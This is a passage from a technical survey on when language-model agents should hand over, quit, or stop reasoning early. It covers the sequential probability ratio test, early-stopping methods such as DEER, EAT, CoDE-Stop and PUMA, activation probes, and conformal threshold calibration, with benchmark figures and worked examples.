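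For the tool call that costs 1, utility is the negative of cost. The advantage of calling is −2 + 10(1 − c) = 8 − 10c, which is positive when confidence is below 0.8, as before. This advantage rises steadily with the risk of error, 1 − c, which Lin and colleagues explain is necessary for a threshold on risk to be optimal. Chow's rule meets this condition because declining has a fixed payoff. An agent's trajectory may not meet it, because two trajectories can be equally likely to fail but have different consequences. For example, one may have only opened the wrong file, while the other has sent an email to the wrong person.

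In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They replayed agents in ALFWorld, the simulated household, to a chosen point and then ran every option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Their failure score was reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among the points where the score exceeded 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two groups were mixed together along the score, so no threshold could separate them.

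Recalibrating the agent's confidence doesn't improve its decisions, because it keeps the same ranking. A standard correction reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret, the average utility lost by not taking the best option, stayed at 0.318.

With the same inputs and the same kind of model, training the predictor on the outcome of the handover instead of on failure cut the regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Training it on the advantage, which is the difference in value between handing over and continuing, gave 0.152. That difference doesn't show whether both options are bad, which is when quitting is best. Predicting the two values separately gave the lowest regret, 0.069.

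These results used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a controller trained on outcomes handed over in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%. The controller based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every time succeeded in 40%. The agents had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from better handovers rather than from quitting at better times. The benefit was small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work.

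An intervention can also ruin a task that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure and had it interrupt the agent, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Although the critic's AUROC was 0.94, even the least harmful version of the intervention lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% on HotpotQA.

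If p is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues and d the share of successes that it disrupts, the change in the success rate is pr − (1 − p)d. This is positive when

p > d/(r + d)

In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, the agent Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. The formula gives a break-even failure rate of 82%, so the critic should have helped a little, and in the full evaluation its best-supported version gained 2.8 points. Interrupting agents that usually succeed puts more successes at risk, and no version of the critic improved results on HotpotQA or on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The formula describes the average effect of switching the critic on, so a developer can use it to decide whether to deploy a critic but not to choose which trajectories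 to interrupt.

### Stopping at either of two bounds

After a search or more reasoning, the agent faces the same choice again. The classical model of such repeated choices is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test collects observations one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence favors one of two hypotheses strongly enough.

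Suppose a second model checks an answer, approving 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the verdicts so far are if the answer is right than if it is wrong:

rₙ = f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(xₙ), where f(x) = Pr(x | right) / Pr(x | wrong)

Each approval multiplies the ratio by 4 and each rejection divides it by 4. The agent keeps checking while the ratio is between a lower bound A and an upper bound B. With bounds of 1/16 and 16, it accepts the answer once there are two more approvals than rejections, and rejects it once there are two more rejections than approvals. If the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong at the start, these bounds correspond to 6% and 94% confidence that it is right.

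The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 1/B, and the chance of rejecting a right one is at most A. In this example, both error rates are exactly 1/17, or 5.9%, and the test needs 2.9 checks on average. A majority vote over a fixed five checks has nearly the same error rate, 5.8%, so stopping early saves about two of the five checks on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

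*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, adds a cost for each observation. If one check costs more than the worst possible error, the agent shouldn't make any. Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision. An agent that has spent 12 on a question where an error costs 10 should still make another check if it expects that check to save more than it costs.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that this distribution is known under each hypothesis. A language model breaks all of these assumptions:

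- Steps in a chain of thought aren't independent, because the model writes each one after reading the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues note that this makes their errors correlated. Repeated samples can share a mistake too, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn that drawing more of them may leave it in place. If the checker above always repeated its first verdict, two approvals would be worth only one. The true confidence would be 80% instead of 94%, and the agent would accept 20% of wrong answers.
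- The observations also change in kind. A test run, a search result and another paragraph of reasoning are different sorts of evidence, and the prompt grows between them.
- Nobody knows the two distributions. A developer can estimate the checker's 80% and 20% from marked answers, but the rates may differ on new questions.

Wald's test also assumes that the hypotheses stay fixed while the evidence comes in, but an agent may replace its answer halfway through or run a command that changes the files it is checking. The guarantee of fewest observations therefore doesn't apply to agents, although a controller can still use two bounds, one for finishing and one for giving up. A related approach treats a model's repeated revision of its own answer as a stopping problem. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Hammar and colleagues obtained a stopping threshold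 that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

All these problems are cases of the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent can't see the true state of the world, keeps a probability for each possible state and chooses actions for their long-run reward. Lin and colleagues point out that the classical methods usually need an explicit model of how the world changes and what each observation reveals, which language-model agents generally lack. Cai and colleagues use the framework for their survey but acknowledge that current models don't explicitly keep such probabilities or update them by Bayes' rule.

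## Stopping a chain of thought when the answer looks settled

Reasoning models often reach their answer long before they stop writing. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) made five open-weight models answer after every reasoning step on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first given its final answer. Early stopping is meant to save those tokens by ending the chain of thought before the model would end it itself.

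A controller can't cut all the text that follows the first appearance of the final answer, because it has to decide while the model is still writing. Min and colleagues could find that point because they had the whole chain. A model may also give an answer, abandon it and come back to it much later.

### Interrupting the reasoning

Most early-stopping methods get their signal by making the model answer before it has finished. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, describe the procedure in detail:

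1. The model reasons up to a checkpoint, which may be a fixed number of tokens, the end of a paragraph or a word such as "Wait".
2. The controller copies the reasoning so far, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final answer:", and has the model complete the text. The result is a provisional answer.
3. The controller computes a signal from the provisional answer, and sometimes from earlier ones too.
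4. If the signal passes its threshold, the agent returns the provisional answer. Otherwise the controller discards the copy, and the model resumes the original chain where it left off.

One of their logged examples is a problem about ages. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The ratio has 18 parts of nine years each, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and got this right. Its provisional answers along the way were:

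| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first two answers give Allen's age today, which is only part of the solution. The best place to stop is at 512 tokens, when 109 first appears, and stopping there would save about half of the reasoning. But 112 and 119 were also new answers once, and neither lasted, so the controller needs other evidence that 109 will.

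### Confidence in the provisional answer

DEER, a method that Yang and colleagues released in 2025, interrupts the model at words that often mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", and has it give a provisional answer. It then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and ends the reasoning if the mean is above a threshold, typically 0.95.

A model can have high confidence in a wrong provisional answer. If Qwen3-32B had given "99" a probability of 0.97 after 128 tokens, DEER's confidence rule would have accepted it. Because the Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, DEER also requires them to write the marker that ends their reasoning after the provisional answer. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than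 using confidence alone.

EAT, which Xi Wang and colleagues proposed in the same year, decides when to stop without generating a complete provisional answer. At each checkpoint, it adds the end-of-thinking marker and measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. It keeps a running average of how much this entropy varies between checkpoints and ends the reasoning when that variance falls below a threshold. Because the entropy only has to be steady, not low, EAT can also stop when the model keeps giving two answers equal probability. It can therefore end an unproductive chain that DEER would let continue.

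The variance threshold takes some care to set. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, tried four values on 20 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With a threshold of 0.1, the model got 20% of them right using about 2,000 tokens per problem. At 0.001 it got 55% right with 9,400 tokens, and at 0.00001 it got 70% right with 10,400. Lowering the threshold by another factor of 100 added 900 tokens per problem without raising accuracy.

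### Agreement between successive answers

Dynasor, by Fu and colleagues, prompts the model for a provisional answer at fixed token intervals and ends the reasoning after several identical answers in a row. Answer convergence, by Xin Liu and Lu Wang, applies the same test to the answers after successive reasoning steps.

The result depends on how many provisional answers have to match. On the ages problem, a rule that needs two would stop after 128 tokens and return 99, which is wrong. Requiring three would give the right answer, 109, but only after 1,024 tokens. The seven provisional answers add about 33 tokens, bringing the total to about 1,057, only about 8 fewer than the 1,065 used by full reasoning and its final answer.

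Agreement between successive provisional answers is weaker evidence than agreement between separately sampled answers, which each start the question afresh. Successive answers share all of the earlier reasoning, so a mistake or a half-finished calculation carries over from one to the next. When Min and colleagues ran answer convergence on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it removed 91% of the tokens, but average accuracy over the five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%, and the model got none of the 60 AIME problems right.

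### The course of confidence over time

DEER has no way to end a chain if the model's confidence never gets high, and those chains use the most tokens. Hosseini and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's reasoning averaged 12,000 tokens on AIME problems it got right and more than 25,000 on those it got wrong. They also found that confidence tends to rise late in a chain even when the answer is wrong, so early confidence distinguishes right from wrong chains better than late confidence does.

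Their method, CoDE-Stop, has one threshold for finishing and another for giving up. It finishes when confidence reaches 0.925 at the first checkpoint or 0.95 at any later one, which is nearly DEER's rule. For giving up, it counts the checkpoints at which confidence was low and not recovering. Checkpoint i counts as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

where cᵢ is the confidence there. The left side is the confidence the model would have at the next checkpoint if the latest change repeated itself. A fall from 0.70 to 0.50 gives 0.30, which is unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.70, which isn't. The instability score at checkpoint k adds up the unstable checkpoints, with more weight on early ones:

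Dₖ = Σ (ln(Tₖ / Tᵢ) + 1), summed over the unstable checkpoints i up to k

Tᵢ is the number of tokens the model has written by checkpoint i. The reasoning ends when Dₖ reaches a limit, which was 5.3 for Qwen3-4B on AIME.

Suppose the only unstable checkpoints came at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At 7,000 tokens the score is 2.95 + 2.25 = 5.2, and at 8,000 it is 3.08 + 2.39 = 5.5. The chain therefore ends at the first checkpoint after about 7,400 tokens, even if confidence has been stable since the checkpoint at 2,000. So the score is partly a limit on length, and the limit is tighter for chains that start badly. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to remove the effect of length, the method saved almost nothing. But length doesn't fully explain the method's results, because CoDE-Stop also did better than DEER with a simple cap of 40 steps.

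They compared the methods on AIME, MATH-500, the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. These are averages over the four, and the token counts include the provisional answers:

| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4% | 8,344 | 83.3% | 7,532 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,294 | 79.6% | 4,684 |
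| EAT | 73.6% | 6,777 | 78.5% | 6,293 |
| Answer convergence | 51.1% | 3,191 | 61.9% | 3,419 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,960 | 78.1% | 4,287 |

DEER and CoDE-Stop are clearly the best of the four, but both reduce accuracy. On Qwen3-14B, CoDE-Stop saved 43% of the tokens and lost 5.2 points of accuracy. Most of that loss came from GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. DEER was only slightly better there, at 56.0%. Compared with DEER on the same model, CoDE-Stop saved another 8% of the tokens but lost another 1.5 points, which is a poor tradeoff if wrong answers have serious consequences.

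### Why the first stop is so often wrong

Min and colleagues measured how often rules based on confidence or agreement stop a chain on a wrong answer. They replayed the complete chains of their five models on the five benchmarks, took a provisional answer at every step, and found the first step at which each rule would have stopped. The answer at that step was wrong in 44% of cases with a confidence threshold of 0.95, and in 64% with a rule requiring three identical answers in a row.

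These figures include questions that full reasoning would also have got wrong, where stopping early does no harm. Continuing would have corrected 42% of the wrong confidence stops and 55% of the wrong agreement stops. Multiplying the averages suggests that roughly 19 of every 100 confidence stops, and 35 of every 100 agreement stops, gave a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected.

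The first confidence stop was wrong more often on harder questions, in 28% of cases on MATH-500 and 61% on the 2025 AIME problems. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Min and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight matching answers on two hard benchmarks. No setting both saved many tokens and avoided most of the wrong stops.

Checking at every step is itself part of the problem. Suppose the model hasn't yet found the right answer, and each check has a 5% chance of passing a wrong one. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

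1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. (That this equals the error rate for agreement is a coincidence.) To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole chain at 5%, each check could have only a 0.26% chance of passing a wrong answer.

Real checks are correlated. If all 20 checks always gave the same result, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%, so the true figure is usually between 5% and 64%. Correlation also makes it less effective to require two passes in a row. That rule would cut the 64% to about 4% if the checks were independent, but a model that is stuck on a partial result will repeat it, as Qwen3-32B did with 99.

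Good calibration doesn't prevent this. If every chain produced 20 readings of 0.95, the first for a wrong answer and the other 19 for the right one, the readings taken together would be perfectly calibrated, because 95% of them would belong to right answers. But a controller that stopped at the first reading above 0.9 would be wrong every time. A developer therefore has to test the stopping rule on whole chains, which is also how the methods with error guarantees set their thresholds.

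### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

One way to have fewer false alarms is to check the answer less often, at points where the reasoning seems to have run its course. PUMA, the method of Min and colleagues, looks for steps that add nothing new. It works in four stages:

1. PUMA splits the reasoning into steps, mostly of 200 to 1,000 characters. A small model turns each step into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to the step before.
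2. If the similarity is above 0.35, PUMA flags the step as redundant and takes a provisional answer. The answer's confidence has to be above 0.98.
3. The model keeps reasoning until the next flagged step, where PUMA takes a second provisional answer.
4. The reasoning ends if the two answers match and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03. Otherwise the model carries on.

After 50 steps, a fallback rule also ends the reasoning if the model produces a run of redundant steps and at least one provisional answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

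Min and colleagues trained the small model on about 700,000 examples of redundant and new steps. It wrongly flags about 6% of new steps as redundant. Over a long chain, this produces several false flags, so PUMA still needs the answer check.

Across the five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens than full reasoning. Min and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are its averages over the five benchmarks:

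| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Checking the answer at every step | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the agreement check | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Without the fallback | 59.2% | 22.6% |

The third row is direct evidence that frequent checking lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points when there were 3.3 times as many checks, with the same tests on the answer.

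It is less certain that PUMA makes a model more accurate than full reasoning. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, and each year of AIME has only 30 problems. For this model, most of the gain came from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, the equivalent of three problems. On OlympiadBench, a much larger set, accuracy fell by two points. Two other models also had slightly higher averages but lost 0.9 and 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. PUMA seems to save about a quarter of the tokens, with a small loss of accuracy on most mathematics problems.

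All of these methods work best when the answer is a number or a letter. A provisional essay or long program takes a lot of computation to produce and is hard to compare with the next one. Xiang and colleagues avoid provisional answers. When the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, their method shows it the question and the reasoning so far and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. Only a score of 100 ends the chain. On three Qwen3 models, this shortened the output by 29% to 35%, and the largest loss of accuracy was 0.9 points.

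This is a form of stated confidence, and how well it worked depended on how the request was presented. Presenting the reasoning as a text to be judged gave 95.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with an average length of 2,247 tokens. Putting the same request inside the model's ongoing reasoning lowered accuracy to 94.2% and raised the average length to 3,254 tokens.

### When the checks cost more than they save

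Papers on early stopping often report how much shorter the reasoning became but leave out the tokens generated when the method interrupts the reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues counted both for a method named Think or Not, which generates a list of candidate answers at the end of every sentence. On Qwen3-4B, it made the reasoning 21% shorter but used 40% more tokens in total than full reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it used twice as many tokens in total as full reasoning.

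Min and colleagues also found that better-known methods sometimes use more tokens than full reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Dynasor made the 7-billion-parameter model use about three times as many tokens. On Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, DEER used 31% more tokens on average over the five main benchmarks, and more than four times as many on GPQA-Diamond.

Hosseini and colleagues ran DEER with that same model on GPQA-Diamond, and it *saved* 18% of the tokens. Such a large gap probably comes from differences in implementation. Dong and colleagues, for example, found that a provisional answer took 4 to 11 tokens on average when they cut it off at the first line break, but up to 43 when they let the model keep explaining. The model uses those extra tokens again each time it is interrupted.

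The other cost is rereading the reasoning. Some serving software keeps the processed text in memory, so the model can branch off to answer and then resume without rereading anything. Otherwise, the developer has to send back the whole chain so far for every provisional answer and again for every resumption. For the ages problem, if a controller checks at every point in the table and stops at 768 tokens, the model writes 796 tokens, including the provisional answers, and the controller sends back 3,328 tokens of reasoning. If input costs a quarter as much as output, the total costs as much as 1,628 output tokens, compared with 1,065 for letting the model finish. A further 90% discount for cached input lowers the total to 879, which makes stopping early cheaper again.

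Generating fewer tokens doesn't always make answers faster. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues found that DEER cut the average output from 4,480 tokens to 2,601 but raised the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. They partly attribute this to DEER's software, which makes every question in a batch wait until all of them are ready to be checked. Dong and colleagues used software that kept the reasoning in memory, and their response times fell in proportion to the tokens saved.

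### Reading the activations instead

A developer with access to the model's activations can avoid the interruptions. TERMINATOR, by Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), runs a small classifier on the activations at every token and ends the reasoning when most of the classifier's last ten predictions are to stop.

TERMINATOR's training data consists of complete chains of thought in which another language model found where the final answer first appears. Tokens before that place are labeled 0 and later ones 1. The final answer is the reasoning model's own, right or wrong, so the training needs no answer key. TERMINATOR therefore estimates whether the model has reached the answer it would end with anyway, and its score doesn't measure whether that answer is right.

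On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, TERMINATOR shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average. Running the classifier slowed Qwen3-8B by 11%, but the average time per MATH-500 problem still fell from 33 to 14 seconds because the model wrote much less. Like other hidden-state probes, the classifier did worse on material unlike its training data. A version trained only on programming problems shortened the reasoning on GPQA by just 4%, although accuracy there was slightly higher than with a version trained on science questions.

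In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Their probe uses the activations from the whole chain so far to estimate a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. When one option's probability passes a threshold, the reasoning ends and the probe's choice becomes the answer, without the model having to state one.

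Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when a probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the performance and saved half the tokens, even though Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe on MMLU questions. The test sets were small, with 528 and 157 questions. The method also requires a short list of possible answers, because the probe can only choose among given options and can't produce open-ended answers such as proofs.

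The large saving on MMLU-Redux comes from reasoning that doesn't change the answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% throughout. The probe's confidence also stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish in 215 of 522 MMLU responses. A controller could skip the chain of thought entirely for questions like these.

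## Limiting the answers lost to early stopping

Min and colleagues replayed complete chains and found that a confidence threshold of 0.95 doesn't keep errors to 5%. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold needed for a 5% error rate depends on the signal, the model and the task. A developer can instead start by deciding how many answers may be lost to early stopping, then use questions with known answers to find a threshold that stays within that limit.

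Dong and colleagues call a question lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly and early stopping doesn't. Stopping after 256 tokens would lose the question about Allen's age, because the provisional answer at that point is 112 instead of 109. The lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that a stopping rule loses, and accuracy can't fall by more than this share. It may fall by less, because early stopping sometimes keeps a right answer that the model would have abandoned with more reasoning.

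### From labelled questions to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, let the model finish its reasoning on each, and record the provisional answers along the way.
2. Replay every candidate threshold on these records and count the questions it loses.
3. Allow for the small size of the sample, and reject any threshold that might exceed the limit.
4. Of the thresholds that pass, use the one with the lowest cost.

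The third step is needed because a measured loss is only an estimate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a threshold loses 10 of 200 questions. Its measured loss is 5%, but its true loss could easily be 6% or 7%. Trying a hundred thresholds makes this worse because some will look safe by luck. The fourth step tends to select them, since the thresholds that stop earliest usually use the least computation.

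*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats every threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. If a threshold really lost 5% of questions, the chance of seeing four or fewer losses among 200 would be 2.6%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.2%. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of approving an unsafe threshold can therefore allow at most four losses, so the measured loss on those 200 questions must be at most 2% to support a limit of 5%.

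The developer can test many thresholds in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and stop at the first failure. The individual tests don't need the stronger evidence that running many tests usually requires, because the developer can't approve any unsafe threshold without first approving the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer has to fix the order before seeing the results, but can then use any approved threshold, even one chosen for how little computation it uses on the same questions.

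The upper-confidence-bound method comes from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. It adds a safety margin to the measured loss and compares the total with the limit α. In its simplest form, a threshold passes if

measured loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) < α

and every more cautious threshold passes too. Here n is the number of questions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The method assumes that the true loss never falls as the threshold becomes more aggressive, an assumption that Learn-then-Test doesn't need.

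This margin is wide for small samples. With 200 questions and δ = 0.05 it is 8.7 percentage points, so even a threshold that lost no answers would fail to meet a 5% limit. A threshold with no losses needs at least 600 questions to pass, compared with 59 under the calculation in the Learn-then-Test example. Bates and colleagues give the simple formula only as an illustration and advise using the exact binomial calculation when each outcome is either right or wrong. When Dong and colleagues used the simple margin in their procedure, the average saving from their stopping rule fell from 22.7% of tokens to 0.9%. Eleven of their 15 tests had samples of 500 questions or fewer.

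Both methods assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample. The limit applies only to the average over all questions, so a rule that loses 4% of answers overall may lose a far larger share on hard questions. Even with the guarantee, when δ = 0.05, up to one sample in 20 may lead the developer to approve a threshold that loses more answers than the limit allows.

### Giving up on questions that make no progress

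Like CoDE-Stop, Conformal Thinking can abandon a question as well as finish it, but it sets both thresholds from labelled questions. The upper threshold ends the reasoning when confidence is high enough, as in DEER. The lower threshold ends the reasoning without an answer when confidence is too low, and it rises as the chain gets longer:

λ(w) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens used so far and B is the maximum number the model may use. The threshold rises from about l to about u. The parameter s sets where in the budget the rise is centred, and c sets how steep it is.

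For example, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the lower threshold is 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000. A chain whose confidence stays at 0.3 ends at about 4,300 tokens. A constant lower threshold would never end that chain, because it ends a chain only when confidence falls.

Each threshold has its own loss. The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the model stops there with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than the lost-correct risk because it counts questions that full reasoning would also have got wrong. When the model abandons a question at the lower threshold, the loss is the fraction of the remaining checks at which its provisional answer would have been right. If ten checks remain and the answer would have been right at six of them, the loss is 0.6.

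A limit on the second loss is not a limit on the number of right answers given up, because this loss gives little weight to answers that come late. If the model would have found the right answer only at the last of the ten checks, the loss for abandoning the question is only 0.1. In the extreme case, a controller could abandon half of all questions in this way and still have a loss of 5%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. They drew 40 random splits, each with 50 problems for setting the thresholds and the rest for testing, and tried limits from 0 to 1. The signals were the confidence of the provisional answer, EAT's entropy, a hidden-state probe and the number of tokens. With the safety margin, the loss on the test problems stayed below the limit. Without it, the average loss over the splits was also acceptable, but many individual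 splits exceeded the limit. This happened most often with the lower threshold, which has more parameters to fit to the 50 problems.

The test is less demanding than it looks. Wang and colleagues used the simple margin, which is 17 points for 50 questions and δ = 0.05. Their thresholds therefore had a lot of room for error and couldn't have met a 5% limit. They also let the procedure choose among signals without widening the margin to account for the extra candidates. Setting the two thresholds one after the other can also raise the error rate among the remaining answers, if the lower threshold abandons a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

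Giving up on questions saves more tokens when the model can't solve many of them. Wang and colleagues pooled problems from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, labelled each one solvable if Qwen3-8B got it right with the full budget, and built test sets with three different mixes. When solvable problems outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one, the upper threshold provided most of the savings and the lower one added little. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable problems for each solvable one, the upper threshold alone saved little because many chains never reached it and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold then cut token use at similar accuracy, even though abandoned questions counted as wrong. Most of the solvable problems stopped at the upper threshold and most of the unsolvable ones at the lower.

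The lower threshold abandoned too many questions that the model would have solved when the labelled questions had short chains of thought and the test questions had long ones. Its schedule is measured in tokens, so a model that needs 15,000 tokens for a problem will seem to make no progress on a schedule fitted to problems that need 5,000. The upper threshold was much less affected, except when the signal was the token count itself.

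### Comparison with a fixed token budget

A fixed token budget stops the model's reasoning at the same length on every question. It needs no confidence signal and interrupts the model only once. Papers on early stopping usually report savings against full reasoning, which doesn't show how much a fixed budget would have saved.

Dong and colleagues tested budgets and stopping rules on the same 15 combinations of model and benchmark, using five benchmarks and four open-weight models (two Qwen3 models and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1). Their learned rule, LearnStop, takes provisional answers at up to 14 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a small classifier combines eight features: two for how far the reasoning has gone, two for the probabilities of the provisional answer, three for its agreement with earlier answers, and one for how often words such as "wait" appear.

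The classifier predicts whether stopping would leave a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right. If full reasoning would also fail, stopping does no harm, even when the provisional answer is wrong. A version trained to predict whether the provisional answer was right kept reasoning on questions the model would get wrong anyway, and on MMLU-Pro it saved less reasoning than LearnStop with all four models.

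Learn-then-Test then set both the length of the budget and LearnStop's threshold, with a 5% limit on lost questions and δ = 0.05. Over 50 random divisions of the questions into calibration and test halves, LearnStop saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. These averages hide large differences between benchmarks, as the results for Qwen3-32B show:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Accuracy, fixed budget | Tokens saved, LearnStop | Accuracy, LearnStop |
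|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.8% | 33.6% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 93.8% | 18.3% | 91.7% | 28.7% | 91.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.0% | 4.7% | 63.7% | 19.2% | 62.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.3% | 33.4% | 79.7% | 19.2% | 79.6% |

LearnStop did much better than the fixed budget on GSM8K and much worse on MMLU-Pro. One reason is that full reasoning got 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 8% for the Qwen3 models on the two mathematics sets. Stopping early can't lose a correct answer on those questions, and a fixed budget cuts short the reasoning on all the long ones without having to identify them.

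That can't be the whole explanation, because the models fail even more often on GPQA-Diamond, where LearnStop won. A single budget is at a disadvantage there because some right answers arrive very late. With the Qwen3 models, one right answer in ten settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A budget long enough for these late answers saves few tokens on the other questions.

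Rules based on a single signal did worse than the fixed budget. Dong and colleagues built four of them, using confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence, and agreement between successive answers, and deployed whichever passing threshold saved the most. This saved about 12.5% on average, and saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% limit, and few questions pass such a threshold early. Testing four signals together also requires stronger evidence for each, which lowers the saving somewhat, but agreement tested alone still saved less than the budget in 14 combinations. These were simplified versions of the signals in DEER, EAT and answer convergence, so the result doesn't rank the original systems. It does mean that a saving measured against full reasoning is weak evidence that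 a confidence signal is useful.

Which method is better also depends on the limit and the price. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. The savings in the table assume that the server keeps the reasoning in memory. If the developer has to send the text back at a quarter of the output price, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints is no cheaper than full reasoning at any approved threshold for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. The fixed budget still saves about a quarter of the cost on both.

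A developer can test both on the same labelled questions and deploy the approved candidate that saves the most. This procedure saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using either one. The worst result was on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where it saved 7.6%, while LearnStop alone would have saved 19.2%. There were only 99 calibration questions, and the 5% error allowance was split between two kinds of rule, so a threshold could pass only if early stopping lost none of their answers.

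### Hidden-state probes with calibrated thresholds

Two other methods set a threshold for a hidden-state probe, so the model doesn't have to keep generating provisional answers. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether an answer given now would match the model's final answer, and chose the threshold with Learn-then-Test. Stopping at an answer that matches the final one can't lose a correct answer, and the training labels, like TERMINATOR's, need no answer key. Wu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right, but it was overconfident, which they attribute to questions that the model never solves.

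On 50 held-out questions from the dataset used for training, Thought Calibration used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy. On AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 it saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it did no better than a fixed token budget. Dong and colleagues got a similar result with their own probe on Qwen3-8B. Their probe saved 14.1% on MATH-500, compared with 13.7% for a fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 31.1%. It may have had a weaker signal, because it read the activations at a single token, while Thought Calibration's probe averaged them over whole reasoning steps.

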